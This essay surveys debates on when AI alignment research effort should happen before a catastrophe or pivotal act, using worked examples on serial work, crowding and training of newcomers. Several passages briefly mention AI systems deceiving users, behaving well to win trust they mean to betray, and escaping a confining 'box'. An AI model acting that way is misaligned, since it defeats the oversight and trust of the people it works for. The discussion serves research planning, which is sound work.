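# When alignment research gets done: how effort is distributed before an AI catastrophe or a pivotal act

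## Alignment effort as a curve over time: terms and arithmetic

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Many researchers in the field think this work has a deadline, the date when either an advanced AI causes a catastrophe from which humanity cannot recover or someone permanently removes the danger. Only research that exists by then can help, so it matters how much effort goes in beforehand and in which years.

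A post on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish and discuss their work, uses two graphs to show how alignment effort could be distributed over time. The first plots the resources going into alignment, which stay low until a future moment, t', when something happens that brings in far more. The second continues to an existential catastrophe or a "pivotal act", and most of the total effort comes after t', possibly more than 90%. The author credits Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher who studies trends in AI progress, with the framing and several of the arguments, but notes that their views differ.

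The author raises the 90% figure as a possibility and gives no estimate to support it. The author values the picture mainly as a way for people to identify where they disagree, so its terms need to be defined precisely.

### Trigger time and end point

The trigger time, t', is the moment when far more resources start going into alignment. Possible causes in the Alignment Forum argument include a terrible AI accident, documented failures of alignment (such as an AI system caught partly deceiving its users), and an economy in which AI accounts for most of GDP. An accident or a published demonstration of deception happens on a particular date, so it could produce the sharp corner shown in the graph. AI's share of the economy would grow over years, and if money and people followed it, the curve would rise gradually instead.

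The end point, T, is the decisive event after which further alignment work no longer matters. The idea owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the subject. His *AGI Ruin* grants that ordinary science might align artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human breadth of ability or more) given a hundred years and unlimited retries, but argues that people must solve the problem in time and "on the first critical try". If the field had unlimited retries, there would be no end point, and the distribution of effort over the years would have little practical importance.

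The end point is either an existential catastrophe or a pivotal act, which is an action, usually imagined as using a powerful AI, that durably removes the danger of others building unsafe AI. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody has named a pivotal act that could be done with an AI weak enough to be safe without special effort, yet "powerful enough to prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later". If he is right, the alignment work has to come before the act, which is why the act counts as an end point.

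A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* points out that people use "pivotal act" in two senses, one of which is gaining control over the world forever. The definition above requires only prevention. People also dispute whether the end point has to be an act. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* favours reaching the same result through a process distributed among many parties, arguing that a single laboratory planning to do it alone would create a more dangerous dynamic between laboratories and militaries. Other critics go further and think the world could turn away from danger without any event that looked important at the time. They compare AI to a nuclear power station, whose safety comes mostly from many layers of defence and seldom from one heroic intervention. Defenders of the term answer that many modest improvements may never be enough to end the period of acute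 risk.

The dispute affects the arithmetic because it concerns how precisely T can be dated. T is a single day if there is a single act, but a distributed process stretches it over years, which makes a phrase such as "the last three years" imprecise.

### What counts as effort

The graph's vertical axis is labeled "resources", which doesn't specify a unit. Researchers are the obvious choice because they can be counted, and headcount is what most people mean when they call the field small. But the count depends on who qualifies. In a LessWrong post whose opening appears in PulseAugur's *AI safety community focuses little on core alignment research*, Chi Nguyen says that most of the AI safety community is not working on making sure that superintelligent AIs share human values, though people often assume that a large part of it works on alignment. A narrow definition like hers puts much less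 early effort on the curve than one that includes everyone with "safety" in their job title.

Effort can also be measured in money, which allows comparison with other dangers. Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, starts from the figure of about $10 million that American policymakers put on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk falls somewhere in the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP each year could be worthwhile, depending on how well the spending works. His estimate covers every means of reducing catastrophic risk from AI, not only alignment research. Spending a constant share of GDP for twenty years gives a nearly flat curve, with about 15% of the total in the last three years (slightly more if the economy grows), so the argument for spending a lot does not by itself support spending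 it late.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) measures effort in computing power, which suits a field whose experiments compete with the training of new models for the same machines. The choice of unit can greatly change how effort appears to be distributed over time. If a team keeps ten members for eighteen years while its computing budget doubles every year, the last three years hold 17% of its effort measured in person-years but about 88% measured in computing power.

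AI labour makes the problem of units worse. If AI systems do much of the research near the end, there is no agreed rate for converting their work into researcher-years. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* notes that such automation would still need computing power, money and staff, and could fail if people underinvest in them. It could also fail for lack of time, since there may be too few months left to do the work even once an AI is good enough to help. A claim that over 90% of effort will come late therefore means little without a stated unit of effort.

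### The step formula and the running example

The simplest version of the curve has two levels. Let a be the yearly effort before the trigger and b the yearly effort after it, and measure time in years from the start of the field. Total effort up to the end point is then

E = a·t' + b·(T − t')

where the first term is the area under the low part of the line and the second the area under the high part. The share that falls after the trigger is b·(T − t') divided by E. With T fixed and b larger than a, total effort shrinks as the trigger moves later, which is why the author of the Alignment Forum argument distrusts limits on computing power that might delay the trigger and leave the end point where it was.

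To illustrate the 90% claim with invented numbers, suppose the field works for 15 years at 1 unit of effort a year, and the trigger then comes 3 years before the end point. The early years contribute 15 units. For that to be only a tenth of the total, the total must be 150 units, and the last 3 years must supply the other 135. That is 45 units a year, so the field would have to grow to 45 times its earlier size.

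It would also have to do so immediately, because the formula allows no time for hiring. If effort climbed in a straight line from 1 unit a year at the trigger, it would need to reach 89 units a year by the end point to give the same total of 135 units. A five-year stretch would lower the required constant level to 27 units a year, and a one-year stretch would raise it to 135.

These numbers are hard to reach if effort is measured in people, who take years to train. They are easier to reach in money, and perhaps easier still in AI labour, because copying a system takes far less time than educating a researcher. The figure also depends on the definition of alignment research. If a strict definition counts only a fifth of the early effort, the early years contain 3 units, and a final stretch at 9 strict units a year is enough to reach 90%. People may disagree about whether the claim is plausible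 partly because they have different units and definitions in mind.

### A share of effort and a share of progress

The arithmetic so far doesn't show how much alignment research the 135 late units would produce. A commenter on an essay by Woods and Ace on the Effective Altruism Forum disputes the premise that a field's progress tracks "the number of people working in that field". There are several reasons to doubt it, and they have different implications for how much the late units would produce.

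One is crowding, which means that when many people enter a field at once, some duplicate each other's work and others take up less promising problems. A common model sets progress per year equal to effort per year raised to a power η, the returns exponent. With η at 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress, and the late years of the running example account for 90% of both. With η at 0.5, the early years still yield 15 units of progress, because each has 1 unit of effort and 1 to any power is 1. Each of the three late years yields the square root of 45, or about 6.7 units, for a total of about 20. The late years then account for 57% of the progress, though they still have 90% of the effort. A related worry in the Alignment Forum argument is that most newcomers would do nothing useful or would rediscover old results.

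The order of the work also matters. *A note about differential technological development* distinguishes labour that many people can do in parallel from serial labour, where each step depends on the one before. Its author thinks alignment needs both and expects only "a handful of years if we're lucky" of serial time once an early form of AGI exists. A problem's serial depth is the number of steps that must be done one after another, however many people work on it. If a solution takes six such steps of a year each, it will not fit into a 3-year final stretch at any level of b. The exponent η does not capture this, because it makes late effort less productive, while serial depth can make some results unreachable however much effort is added.

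Early work can also become obsolete, which has the opposite effect. Research on current systems helps only if future systems resemble them, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that safety research on current machine-learning methods is more likely to be relevant if transformative AI arrives soon. If it arrives late, a unit of effort spent in year 2 may go into a technique that nobody uses by year 18. That would lower the value of the early 15 units and raise the late share of progress, possibly above 90%.

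The sizes of these effects are unknown, so the running example specifies how effort is divided but not how progress is divided. Someone can accept the 90% figure and still think the early years decide the outcome.

### Late concentration without a trigger

A curve can be heavy at the end without any shock. Suppose effort grows at a steady rate r every year. Going back from the end point, each year's effort is the previous one's divided by 1 + r, so the yearly amounts form a geometric series. Over a long history the last k years hold

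1 − (1 + r)^(−k)

of the total. At 25% growth a year the last 3 years hold 1 − 1.25^(−3), or about 49%. The assumption of a long history does little work here: over 18 years, the length of the running example, the figure is just under 50%.

If effort grows by 25% a year, it doubles about every three years. Under steady growth, half of all the work done so far falls within the last doubling period, and slower growth makes that period longer. Someone looking back from the end would find that half the work was recent and might look for an event that caused this, even though none occurred.

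If effort grows by 25% a year, 90% of it falls in roughly the last 10 years (10.3 by the formula), which is too long to count as the last few years. For growth alone to put 90% in the last 3 years, effort would have to rise by about 115% a year, more than doubling every year throughout the field's history. Steady growth therefore easily supports the weaker claim that most of the work comes late, but gives much less support to the stronger claim that over 90% comes in the last few years. The stronger claim requires either a sharp break from steady growth or a growth rate that few fields sustain for long.

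A trigger can also occur with little late concentration. If the trigger in the running example only doubled effort, from 1 unit a year to 2, the last three years would hold 6 of the 21 units, or 29%. The claim that a shock will draw in people and money is therefore separate from the claim that most of the effort will come at the end, and evidence for one may not bear on the other.

A trigger should appear as a break in the yearly figures, close to an event that people in the field can name as their reason for joining. Compound growth leaves no break, and its causes (more university courses, more funders, more jobs at AI companies) would be spread over the whole period.

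### Where the views part

People who argue about this curve disagree on three questions, the first of which is whether a surge will come. The Alignment Forum argument assumes that some event will persuade outsiders, but treats which event as a question to investigate, and proposes asking machine-learning researchers which AI capabilities would make them seriously consider switching to alignment. The curve will be far flatter if the field grows only as fast as its training programmes than if a frightened government or company enlarges it in a year.

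People disagree about whether the surge will produce progress because they disagree about η, serial depth and how much early work stays useful. They also disagree about who or what will do the late work, which matters because AI systems might face different limits from newly hired people.

In the running example, an observer in year 16 would see that effort had jumped but could not tell from the jump whether the catastrophe or pivotal act was two years away or twenty. Under steady growth, there would be no jump to see. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, takes such uncertainty as a working assumption. It considers a broad range of arrival dates for very capable AI plausible, including some before 2030, and concludes that developers need protective measures they can apply at any time. It focuses on measures that fit into current AI development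 and excludes more foundational research that could take many years to produce results, though it acknowledges that such research might bring greater safety benefits.

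## The view that most of the work belongs in the final years

Some writers think that work done late is better, because people who are close to a danger can see what it consists of. On this view, a steep rise in effort at the end need not be a sign of neglect. Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave an early statement of the view in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He wrote about existential risks in general, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and used AI as his main example.

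### Nearsightedness

Ord describes someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may later find that AI was not the most serious risk, or that she worked on the wrong part of the problem. Mainstream AI researchers might have done the same work anyway, or policy work might have mattered more. Ord doesn't blame her for failing to foresee this, but he thinks she exposed herself to bad luck that she could have avoided by waiting.

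He calls the general effect nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to deal with it. All else equal, a unit of labour would be worth more the later it came.

Ord finds it "quite plausible" that specific research done at the time of writing would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He doesn't derive the figure, but he gives four reasons for it: the research could address the wrong risk, take the wrong approach, duplicate what others would have done, or be much easier with tools that people build later. Together, these could reduce the value to less than a tenth even if none is severe on its own. In an invented example, if each reason independently leaves 55% of the value, all four leave 0.55 to the fourth power, or about 9%.

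The first of those doubts matters to someone choosing between AI and, say, engineered pandemics, but not to someone comparing early and late alignment research. Without it, the other three leave about 17%. The discount on the effort curve is therefore smaller than the one Ord had in mind, though still large.

How much nearsightedness matters also depends on how far away the end point is. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading researchers, and he concluded that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. In the running example, a researcher in year 1 is 17 years from the end point and one in year 14 is 4 years from it. A flat tenfold discount would cut the 15 early units to 1.5, about 1% of the total, but it would discount both researchers' work equally.

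### What the early years are for

Ord describes three kinds of work that are more valuable when done early, so he doesn't conclude that people should wait until the danger is near. One is course setting, which means checking whether the whole effort is heading in the wrong direction and changing it if so. His example is a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it should be building more general skills. It wastes less labour if it finds the mistake early.

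Another is self-improvement, which includes education, better time management and political influence, if the gains last and need little upkeep. Organisations can improve themselves too, and Ord especially stresses lowering the chance that an organisation collapses or loses its ability to grow.

Ord uses "growth" to mean labour that produces more labour later. Money invested at a few percent a year above inflation buys about twice as much work after two or three decades. Recruitment can produce faster growth, perhaps more than 10% a year, until the people who are easiest to reach have joined. Ord thinks an hour spent early on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours later. He warns that a movement that grows too quickly may let in more noise, drift from its values or become more likely to collapse.

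If each unit of early recruiting brings in a hundred units of late work, 1.35 units would supply all 135 late units in the running example. But the ratio applies only to people who would not have come anyway, so early recruiting adds little if a shock would bring in the 135 units by itself. This objection is weaker against course setting, because a shock increases the amount of labour there is to direct. An early finding that made the late work 1% more effective would be worth 1.35 units, more than the whole field's effort in an early year.

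Ord therefore recommends building up money, influence and committed supporters first, because they keep their value whatever the last steps turn out to be. Direct research should mostly come later, though some should start early on problems whose steps have to be done in sequence. He thinks an hour spent on growth or on steering could be worth ten times as much as an ordinary hour, which makes the gap between good and bad uses of early labour roughly a hundredfold. He expected career advice to shift over the decades from building the movement to accumulating flexible resources, and finally to specialist technical work.

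### Preparing for final crunch time

Ord explains why late researchers would know what to work on, but says little about how they would work. Eli Tyre took up that question in 2021. He starts from a claim he says he sometimes hears, that it is very hard to know which alignment work is any good this far from transformative AI, and that most of the work will get done in the last few years or months before AGI. On this view, developers will by then have solved most of the hard problems of making AI capable, and alignment researchers will be able to work on the kind of system they need to align. Tyre does not defend the claim, but asks what people should do if it is true. He calls those last years or months "final crunch time".

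The argument for doing most of the work in the final years is that researchers could get better feedback then. Tyre gives two reasons why the alignment work of 2021 was so abstract. The first is a theory that if researchers patch each fault they can see, a badly aligned system may find a way around the patches that they cannot recognise. On this theory, they need a deep theoretical understanding of intelligence, ideally at the level of proof. The second reason is that they had no powerful systems to experiment on. That obstacle weakens near the end, when the available systems resemble the dangerous ones in design and are capable enough to fail in inventive ways. Researchers could then try an approach, watch what happens and try another. Tyre thinks theory might benefit as well, since it often follows practical skill.

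Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose podcast interview partly inspired Tyre, gave examples of such feedback in *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), an interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop. With stronger systems, he said, researchers would see whether an AI behaves well to win trust it means to betray, even after modest efforts to prevent this. They would also see how models behave in situations unlike their training, and whether simple oversight misses things the models know.

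The argument is weakest where Tyre's first reason still holds. If researchers cannot recognise the worst failures, a stronger system gives them plenty of data, but only about the other failures. To recognise the worst ones, someone must already have learned how to look inside a model and interpret what is there.

Given this supposition, Tyre thinks alignment researchers need to be working at the leading edge of AI development, in positions where developers can build their results into the systems they deploy. They should study what they will need in advance, so that they don't have to learn it in the last months. He names machine learning, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and the mathematics of intelligence, and wonders whether neuroscience, geopolitics and computer security would also be useful. He also wants research teams to have better methods, including ways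 to notice early that a line of research is unproductive.

Other items are closer to athletic training. Tyre suggests that researchers set aside a week or a month each year to maximise their output regardless of cost, for example by paying someone to be always available to talk through problems, so that they know how to do it when it counts. He also suggests they find out how much rest gives the most output, because people under pressure tend to take the minimum that keeps them functioning. A commenter from AI Impacts said the group had discussed similar "fire drills" but had never run one. Staff would spend a day or a week acting as if a particular AI breakthrough had just happened.

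Tyre expects radically new AI tools to arrive at least once a month near the end. Researchers who can adopt a tool immediately would gain a great deal, and he suggests that some people work full-time on turning new developments into working routines and teach those routines to others. He also wants researchers who can face the situation without becoming depressed or manic, or deceiving themselves about it. He says he doesn't know how people acquire this steadiness, but guesses that meditation or exposure to physical danger might help.

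He imagines "the few hundred people" on whom everything depends, a much smaller group than a field that has grown 45-fold. In his picture, the work is concentrated late because each hour achieves more then. Suppose effort stays at 1 unit a year for all 18 years of the running example, but an hour in the last three years produces ten times as much progress as an earlier one. The last three years then supply 30 of 45 units of progress, or 67%, without any increase in effort. To reach 90%, a late hour would have to produce 45 times as much as an earlier one.

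Tyre later regretted the name "final crunch time." Yudkowsky had used "crunch time" for the present, the period in which humanity is preparing for a test it must pass, and Tyre added "final" to distinguish the last part of that period. Readers dropped "final" and confused the two meanings. Tyre considered "AI endgame" as a replacement, though he thought it suggested a grand strategy more than a frantic attempt to put together a passable solution.

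### Practice in the midgame, application in the endgame

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an independent alignment organisation, called a similar period the "endgame" in *A freshman year during the AI midgame* (2023), a post about planning his own career. He wrote that the early game, when AI was not a mainstream interest, had just ended. During the midgame, many people care about AI, but the companies building it do not expect their current systems to transform the world. The endgame begins when the companies believe they are building models that will very soon be transformative and might take over. For planning, he assumed four years for the midgame, which was shorter than his median estimate, and three for the endgame. Counting from 2023, the endgame would run from 2027 to 2030.

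Shlegeris regards alignment work in the midgame as "largely practice" for later work. He spent much of his own time constructing artificial cases that he thought resembled later difficulties. He expects that in the endgame researchers will be able to find or produce frightening behaviour in the models they already have, which would make part of that method obsolete. So far, this is close to what Ord and Tyre expect.

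Unlike them, he thinks researchers should not count on having time in the endgame to develop fundamentally new insights or techniques, and should plan mostly to apply techniques whose ingredients are ready. The exception would be if AI systems did most of the research, but he doesn't think people should rely on that.

This second claim implies a limit on what a late surge can achieve. Shlegeris's endgame is as long as the final stretch in the running example. If he is right, most of the 135 late units go into applying, testing and adapting techniques from the 15 early units. The last three years would contain 90% of the effort but perhaps very little of the discovery, and an approach that nobody had developed by year 15 would probably still be missing in year 18. Tyre is more hopeful about what people can discover in a few years, since he thinks experiments on nearly dangerous systems could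 lead to new approaches and then to theory. Neither examines the history of another field that had to make discoveries that quickly.

The "practice" may also be worth more than the word suggests. Shlegeris imagines the head of alignment at an AI company being delighted to hire someone who has spent four years on a single topic, such as what to check when an AI makes so many decisions that people can review only 0.1% of them. Early experience is also useful for questions that experiments may not settle, such as how a particular model could be dangerous in a way that its developers' methods would miss.

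He had assumed that most of his impact would come in the midgame, but became less sure as he thought about it. He still planned to put about 70% of his effort into midgame goals and 20% into learning things with no immediate benefit, and to do a little work on his plans for the endgame.

### The case for waiting altogether

The economist Robin Hanson takes the argument further than Ord. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argues that people will know more later, that saving resources now leaves more to spend then, and that useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs. He applies this even to building a research field, which Ord counts among the best uses of early labour. Hanson asks his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 working on nuclear war or social media addiction. He says a field is worth building only when the time it takes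 to build roughly matches the time until people need it.

Hanson also thinks that if many people warn publicly about AI long before the problem is acute, the public may have learned to discount the warnings by the time they matter.

How widely this argument applies depends on when AI is expected to arrive. Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, perhaps several. He accepted that early work makes sense if AI could arrive suddenly, in one place and with no time to react. If the average wait were two centuries, the chance of a sudden arrival would be about 0.5% in any given year, which he granted would be high enough to justify doing something. But he thought such a jump was unlikely because most innovation comes in many small steps.

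Someone who expects AI sooner can accept all of this reasoning and still reject the conclusion. If a field takes 10 or 15 years to build and the end point is 18 years away, as at the start of the running example, work should begin now by Hanson's own test. He raised the question again in *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022) and remarked that others in the debate seemed not to have engaged with him on it for years.

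### Whether early work is worth little

Even if a late hour is worth ten times an early one, the early hour could still be worth a lot, because the ratio doesn't determine the value of either. Christiano expected better evidence later but still valued early work highly. He guessed that failure to align AI made the future 10% worse in expectation, and that understanding the problem well in advance might reduce this to 5%. With so few people in the field, one more person could easily contribute a thousandth of that change, which would improve the expected value of the future by 1 part in 20,000. He stressed that the numbers were made up. He also thought that even if his own approach to alignment failed, it would probably share subproblems with whatever people needed later.

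A researcher in year 3 can save money for year 17, but she usually can't save her hours unless she turns them into skills, savings or recruits. She therefore has to choose between different uses of the same early hours. Ord does compare these uses, and his case for delaying direct research depends on there being something better to do in the meantime. One of the first commenters on his essay pointed out in 2014 that someone who is good at research and bad at recruiting may have nothing better to do.

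Crowding narrows the gap further. With a returns exponent of 0.5, a little extra effort adds about 6.7 times as much progress in a year with 1 unit of effort as in a year with 45. After a tenfold discount for nearsightedness, a late hour is therefore worth only 1.5 times as much as an early one. With the smaller discount worked out above, which left early alignment research 17% of its value, the early hour is worth slightly more. The inputs are invented, so they can't establish how early and late work compare in the real field, but early hours can be about as valuable as late ones even when early work is severely discounted. If effort stays nearly flat, as with Tyre's few hundred people, this correction doesn't apply and the late hour keeps its full advantage.

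Ord lists exceptions to his advice against early direct research. People may need to do some to learn whether a risk is credible and which parts of it deserve attention. Early research may also earn enough academic respect to draw in mainstream researchers, and a movement that stays abstract for too long will struggle to raise money or keep its members. He classes all of these benefits as indirect because they come through course setting, self-improvement or growth.

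The exceptions cover a good deal of alignment research. If a documented failure is to trigger the surge, someone first has to do the research that documents it. That research could make the surge start earlier, and so have a large effect on the final years, even if its methods are obsolete within a few years and nobody uses them.

Commenters in 2014 went further than Ord. One argued that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk. The same commenter thought a little concrete work teaches things that planning wouldn't, and warned that a movement that postpones its work may disband before doing any. Another suggested that early researchers can do a larger share of the total while the field is small. Someone replied that taking the easy problems first leaves harder ones for everyone else, so the advantage largely cancels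 out unless early results make the field grow.

### Twelve years after the advice

In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who selects posts for the Effective Altruism Forum to feature, drew readers' attention back to Ord's essay. He asked whether the community had divided its resources correctly since 2014, or should have put more into funding, power, general expertise and its own size and cohesion. He also asked readers to vote on a narrower proposition, that over the last decade the community should have invested more in its growth at the expense of research.

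A user called Mjreard leaned towards growth, arguing that the community still lacked the talent and power that big problems demand and had more than once taken people and money away from things that were producing growth. Mjreard hesitated to be very confident because that would mean questioning "a pretty marked success". Ulf Graf thought the community might have done well to invest in growth as the School for Moral Ambition has. He credits that organisation with getting Harvard students to consider meaningful careers over highly paid ones. Clara Torres Latorre said she answered as she did largely because she thinks people who expect dangerous AI soon have more influence on the discussion than their arguments justify.

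These opinions concern a whole movement, and alignment is only one of its causes. None of the three tried to estimate what the decade's research had produced or what the same labour would have achieved if spent on recruitment. The proposition also presents growth and research as alternatives, although Ord had argued that some research is a means to growth.

Torres Latorre is right that Ord's advice depends on how far away the risk is. Ord recommended steering and capacity-building for "the next decade" and more direct research in the decades after that, because he thought most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. On that timetable, the shift towards direct research was due to begin around 2024, and anyone who expected the end point sooner had reason to shift earlier. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026, Ord still recommends slow investments such as founding new research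 fields, and now lists foundational research alongside them.

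## The view that late effort cannot replace early research

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks a field would run out of time if it started slowly and hired heavily near the end, on the theory that a late hour of research is worth more than an early one. Some of the work consists of long sequences of steps, and a field that begins them late cannot catch up by adding people.

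### Why researchers may not stack

Soares has argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many people don't finish the work in a quarter of the time. A larger field makes more separate attempts at the problem, and one of them may succeed, but each attempt takes as long as before.

Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, looked for ways around this. One commenter, drawing on experience in academia, thought two researchers make each other more productive only if they frame a new problem in similar ways and get on well. The commenter put the odds of such a match at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000, even among competent people interested in the topic. If those odds apply to each pair, a group of ten, which has 45 pairs, would probably contain no match. A group of 450 has about 101,000 pairs and would contain about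 100 to 500 matches. A 45-fold expansion would therefore help, provided the partners could find each other in time.

Another participant proposed setting up a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, assuming that perhaps 1% would succeed. If each team has an independent 1% chance, a hundred teams have a 63% chance of at least one success. But adding teams would not make any one of them finish sooner.

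### Serial and parallel work

In a toy model by Soares, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that people can work on simultaneously, so 180 people could do them in five years. He thinks 1,800 people over ten years is more realistic, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years form four chains of 25 years each, which hiring more people can't shorten. If AGI is 26 years away and someone brings it two years closer, researchers won't have time to finish the chains, even if the field gets all 900 parallel person-years in exchange.

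The chains need only four people at a time and make up 10% of the labour, the same as the early share in the running example. A field like Soares's could therefore do 90% of its work in the final years, and its success could still depend on what four people had started decades before. If it had only 18 years in total, as in the running example, it would fail whatever it did.

Soares agrees that a large late workforce could help with some things. His clearest example of work that can be done in parallel is studying the first artificial mind. If developers had built a reasonably comprehensible system and had good tools for looking inside it, enough people might work out what it was thinking and how. He can imagine most of the person-years ever spent on alignment going into this, though he doubts the field will get that far. Effort would then rise as steeply as the 90% claim requires, because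 many people could usefully work on the system once it existed.

His rule of thumb is that research parallelises better the closer it is to observing how current systems behave, while research that depends on having the right concepts is more serial. He thinks fields often build on subtly bad concepts until a new generation knows enough to see what is wrong and is young enough to try something else. He sees this pattern in mathematical analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics. If alignment needs three such rounds, he expects five years of intense work not to be enough, however many people take part.

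Soares names these fields but doesn't date the rounds or look for fields that moved faster. The history of quantum physics could support either side. Physicists worked out most of the modern theory between 1925 and 1927, which would fit into a three-year final stretch, but they had already spent 25 years on partial theories that didn't work.

### Byrnes on the endgame

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AGI, set out the practical difficulties of late work in *"Endgame Safety" for AGI* (2023). He defines endgame safety as the work that people couldn't or didn't do before they had algorithms powerful enough to get irreversibly out of control. He accepts that some of it is unavoidable. For every line of an AGI's source code, engineers should ask what would happen if it contained a bug or a cosmic ray flipped a bit, and they can't do that until the code exists. He also expects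 people to notice some larger problems only once they are building the system.

Byrnes rejects the idea that people should therefore bring the endgame closer. He compares it to having all the alignment researchers hibernate for some years and then resume work, when they could have worked through those years too. After a commenter doubted that anyone seriously held the view he was attacking, Byrnes added a more careful version, in which an earlier endgame would also be slower because less spare computing power would have accumulated. He thinks this version depends on guessing which bottlenecks will appear in which order, and expects such guesses to be unreliable.

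He also rejects the argument that resources should move from early research to late research because late researchers will know more. He agrees that they will, but expects them to have very little time, because if a careful developer waits, someone less careful will probably deploy AGI first. He also thinks delay will be harder to arrange once many powerful actors think they can win by sprinting. Soares expects little time for similar reasons. He thinks several groups will make the key discoveries at about the same time, that researchers will publish most of the important insights before anyone decides to keep them secret, and that poor computer security will let others leak.

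Byrnes thinks conceptual research will probably take years, and that persuading others of its results could take years more, because people have to refine arguments, gather evidence and work out how to teach counterintuitive ideas. He notes that evolution and plate tectonics won acceptance partly because the holdouts died, and points to two prominent AI researchers, Yann LeCun and Jeff Hawkins, who have seen what he considers good counterarguments and remain unconvinced. When a commenter objected that Hawkins has reasons for his position, Byrnes agreed, but said he had written at length about why he thinks those reasons are wrong. Long disagreement shows that consensus is slow, but one would also expect it if the case for danger were weaker than Byrnes believes.

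Supporting tools also take time to design, build and debug. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper, argues that the same is true of organisations, and that progress with automated research depends on building institutional capacity. It disputes forecasts that most alignment work will occur in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

Even a clear demonstration of a failure, of the kind Tyre and Christiano hope for, may not help much. Byrnes points out that someone who can reliably reproduce deception in an early AGI may still not know how to remove it, and a patch may only hide it. The real remedy might be to abandon the design at a point when there is no time left to build another. Early hints about safety are useful partly because they can influence which design developers choose before one route to AGI is nearly complete and a safer route, years behind, can't catch up.

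A commenter agreed with Byrnes but thought that if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for half a century, alignment research would at some point have stopped progressing, because researchers need some idea of what AGI will look like and something to test their methods on. The commenter thought the field was still very far from the point where progress would stop.

### What newcomers would do

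John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has an impression similar to the concern in the Alignment Forum argument that most newcomers would achieve nothing or repeat old work. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), he guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI. He was answering people who wanted to fund almost everyone, as venture capitalists back many companies in the hope of a few large successes. That strategy requires the bets to be uncorrelated. If 75 of the hundred teams imagined earlier start with the same idea and never move on from it, they amount to one attempt, and the chance that at least one team succeeds falls from 63% to about 23%.

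Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied that these were reasonable directions, though more like whole research topics than ideas for a solution. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* notes that leading AI developers have since proposed to solve alignment in roughly this way, and criticises them for it. Experienced researchers clearly disagree about what belongs on a list of bad ideas.

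The Alignment Forum author proposes such a list as one remedy. The author's example is a web page about "boxing", which means confining an AI so that it can't affect the outside world. Anyone with a boxing plan must show both that the box is sealed and that the AI can do something useful enough for a pivotal act through whatever channels remain. The author wants similar documents on interpretability and learning from human feedback, so that newcomers don't spend their first year on a known dead end.

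People can write these documents only if they know what failed. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* criticizes MIRI's secrecy for leaving outsiders unable to learn what it had tried in some areas, or how the attempts had gone. The refutations may also be wrong. Radford Neal, commenting on Wentworth's post, worried that newcomers who get used to hearing why an idea won't work will stop looking for flaws in the explanation. He thought a written dismissal was easier to question than a mentor's, which favours documents. Wentworth said he gave the people he trained little feedback on their ideas because he wanted them to find the flaws themselves.

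The Alignment Forum author also recommends specifying subproblems clearly enough for outsiders to make progress on them. Funders could then offer prizes, or pay researchers who have no interest in alignment. The author thinks specifying subproblems this clearly is very hard, and it is conceptual work of the kind Soares considers serial. If nobody has done it by the trigger time, the newcomers will have to wait for it or work without it.

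The remaining remedy is training that works for a field of 10,000 as well as for the thousand or so people who wanted to do alignment research when the author wrote. Wentworth's tentative impression was that a programme he helped teach saved its median participant about three years in learning to develop good research ideas. One commenter put the usual path at about five years. On those figures, a person who enters the running example at the trigger and trains in the usual way does not finish before the three-year final stretch ends. With the programme, she finishes after two years and has one year left for research. If all 44 extra units of labour a year come from such people, the final stretch contains about 47 units of trained work, compared with the 135 units of effort shown on the curve.

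Ryan Kidd, who helps run the same programme, thinks the shortage of research leads is the main obstacle. In *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023) he argues that short timelines are a reason to work more in parallel, because the existing teams may not have enough serial time. He also wants research agendas that would fail in different ways. Courses for engineers and research assistants can grow quickly because machine-learning tutors are plentiful, but training leads requires experienced mentors, who are scarce. Kidd says Redwood Research shrank partly because it couldn't train or hire enough research managers, while MIRI ended a long hiring freeze and took on five people as soon as one suitable lead joined.

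If every lead can direct five people, a field of 45 units needs 7.5 units of leads. The early field in the running example has only 1 unit of labour a year, so it would supply far too few leads even if everyone in it became one. A slower rise would give the field time to train more leads, but the step curve leaves no time for this.

A shared paradigm, meaning agreed concepts and methods, would make newcomers useful much sooner. Wentworth said in 2022 that scaling up research ultimately requires such a paradigm, and that finding one is a technical problem. In a later postmortem, *The Field of AI Alignment*, he said his hope that the field would reach a shared paradigm and speed up was "basically dead".

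### How much progress the late years would contain

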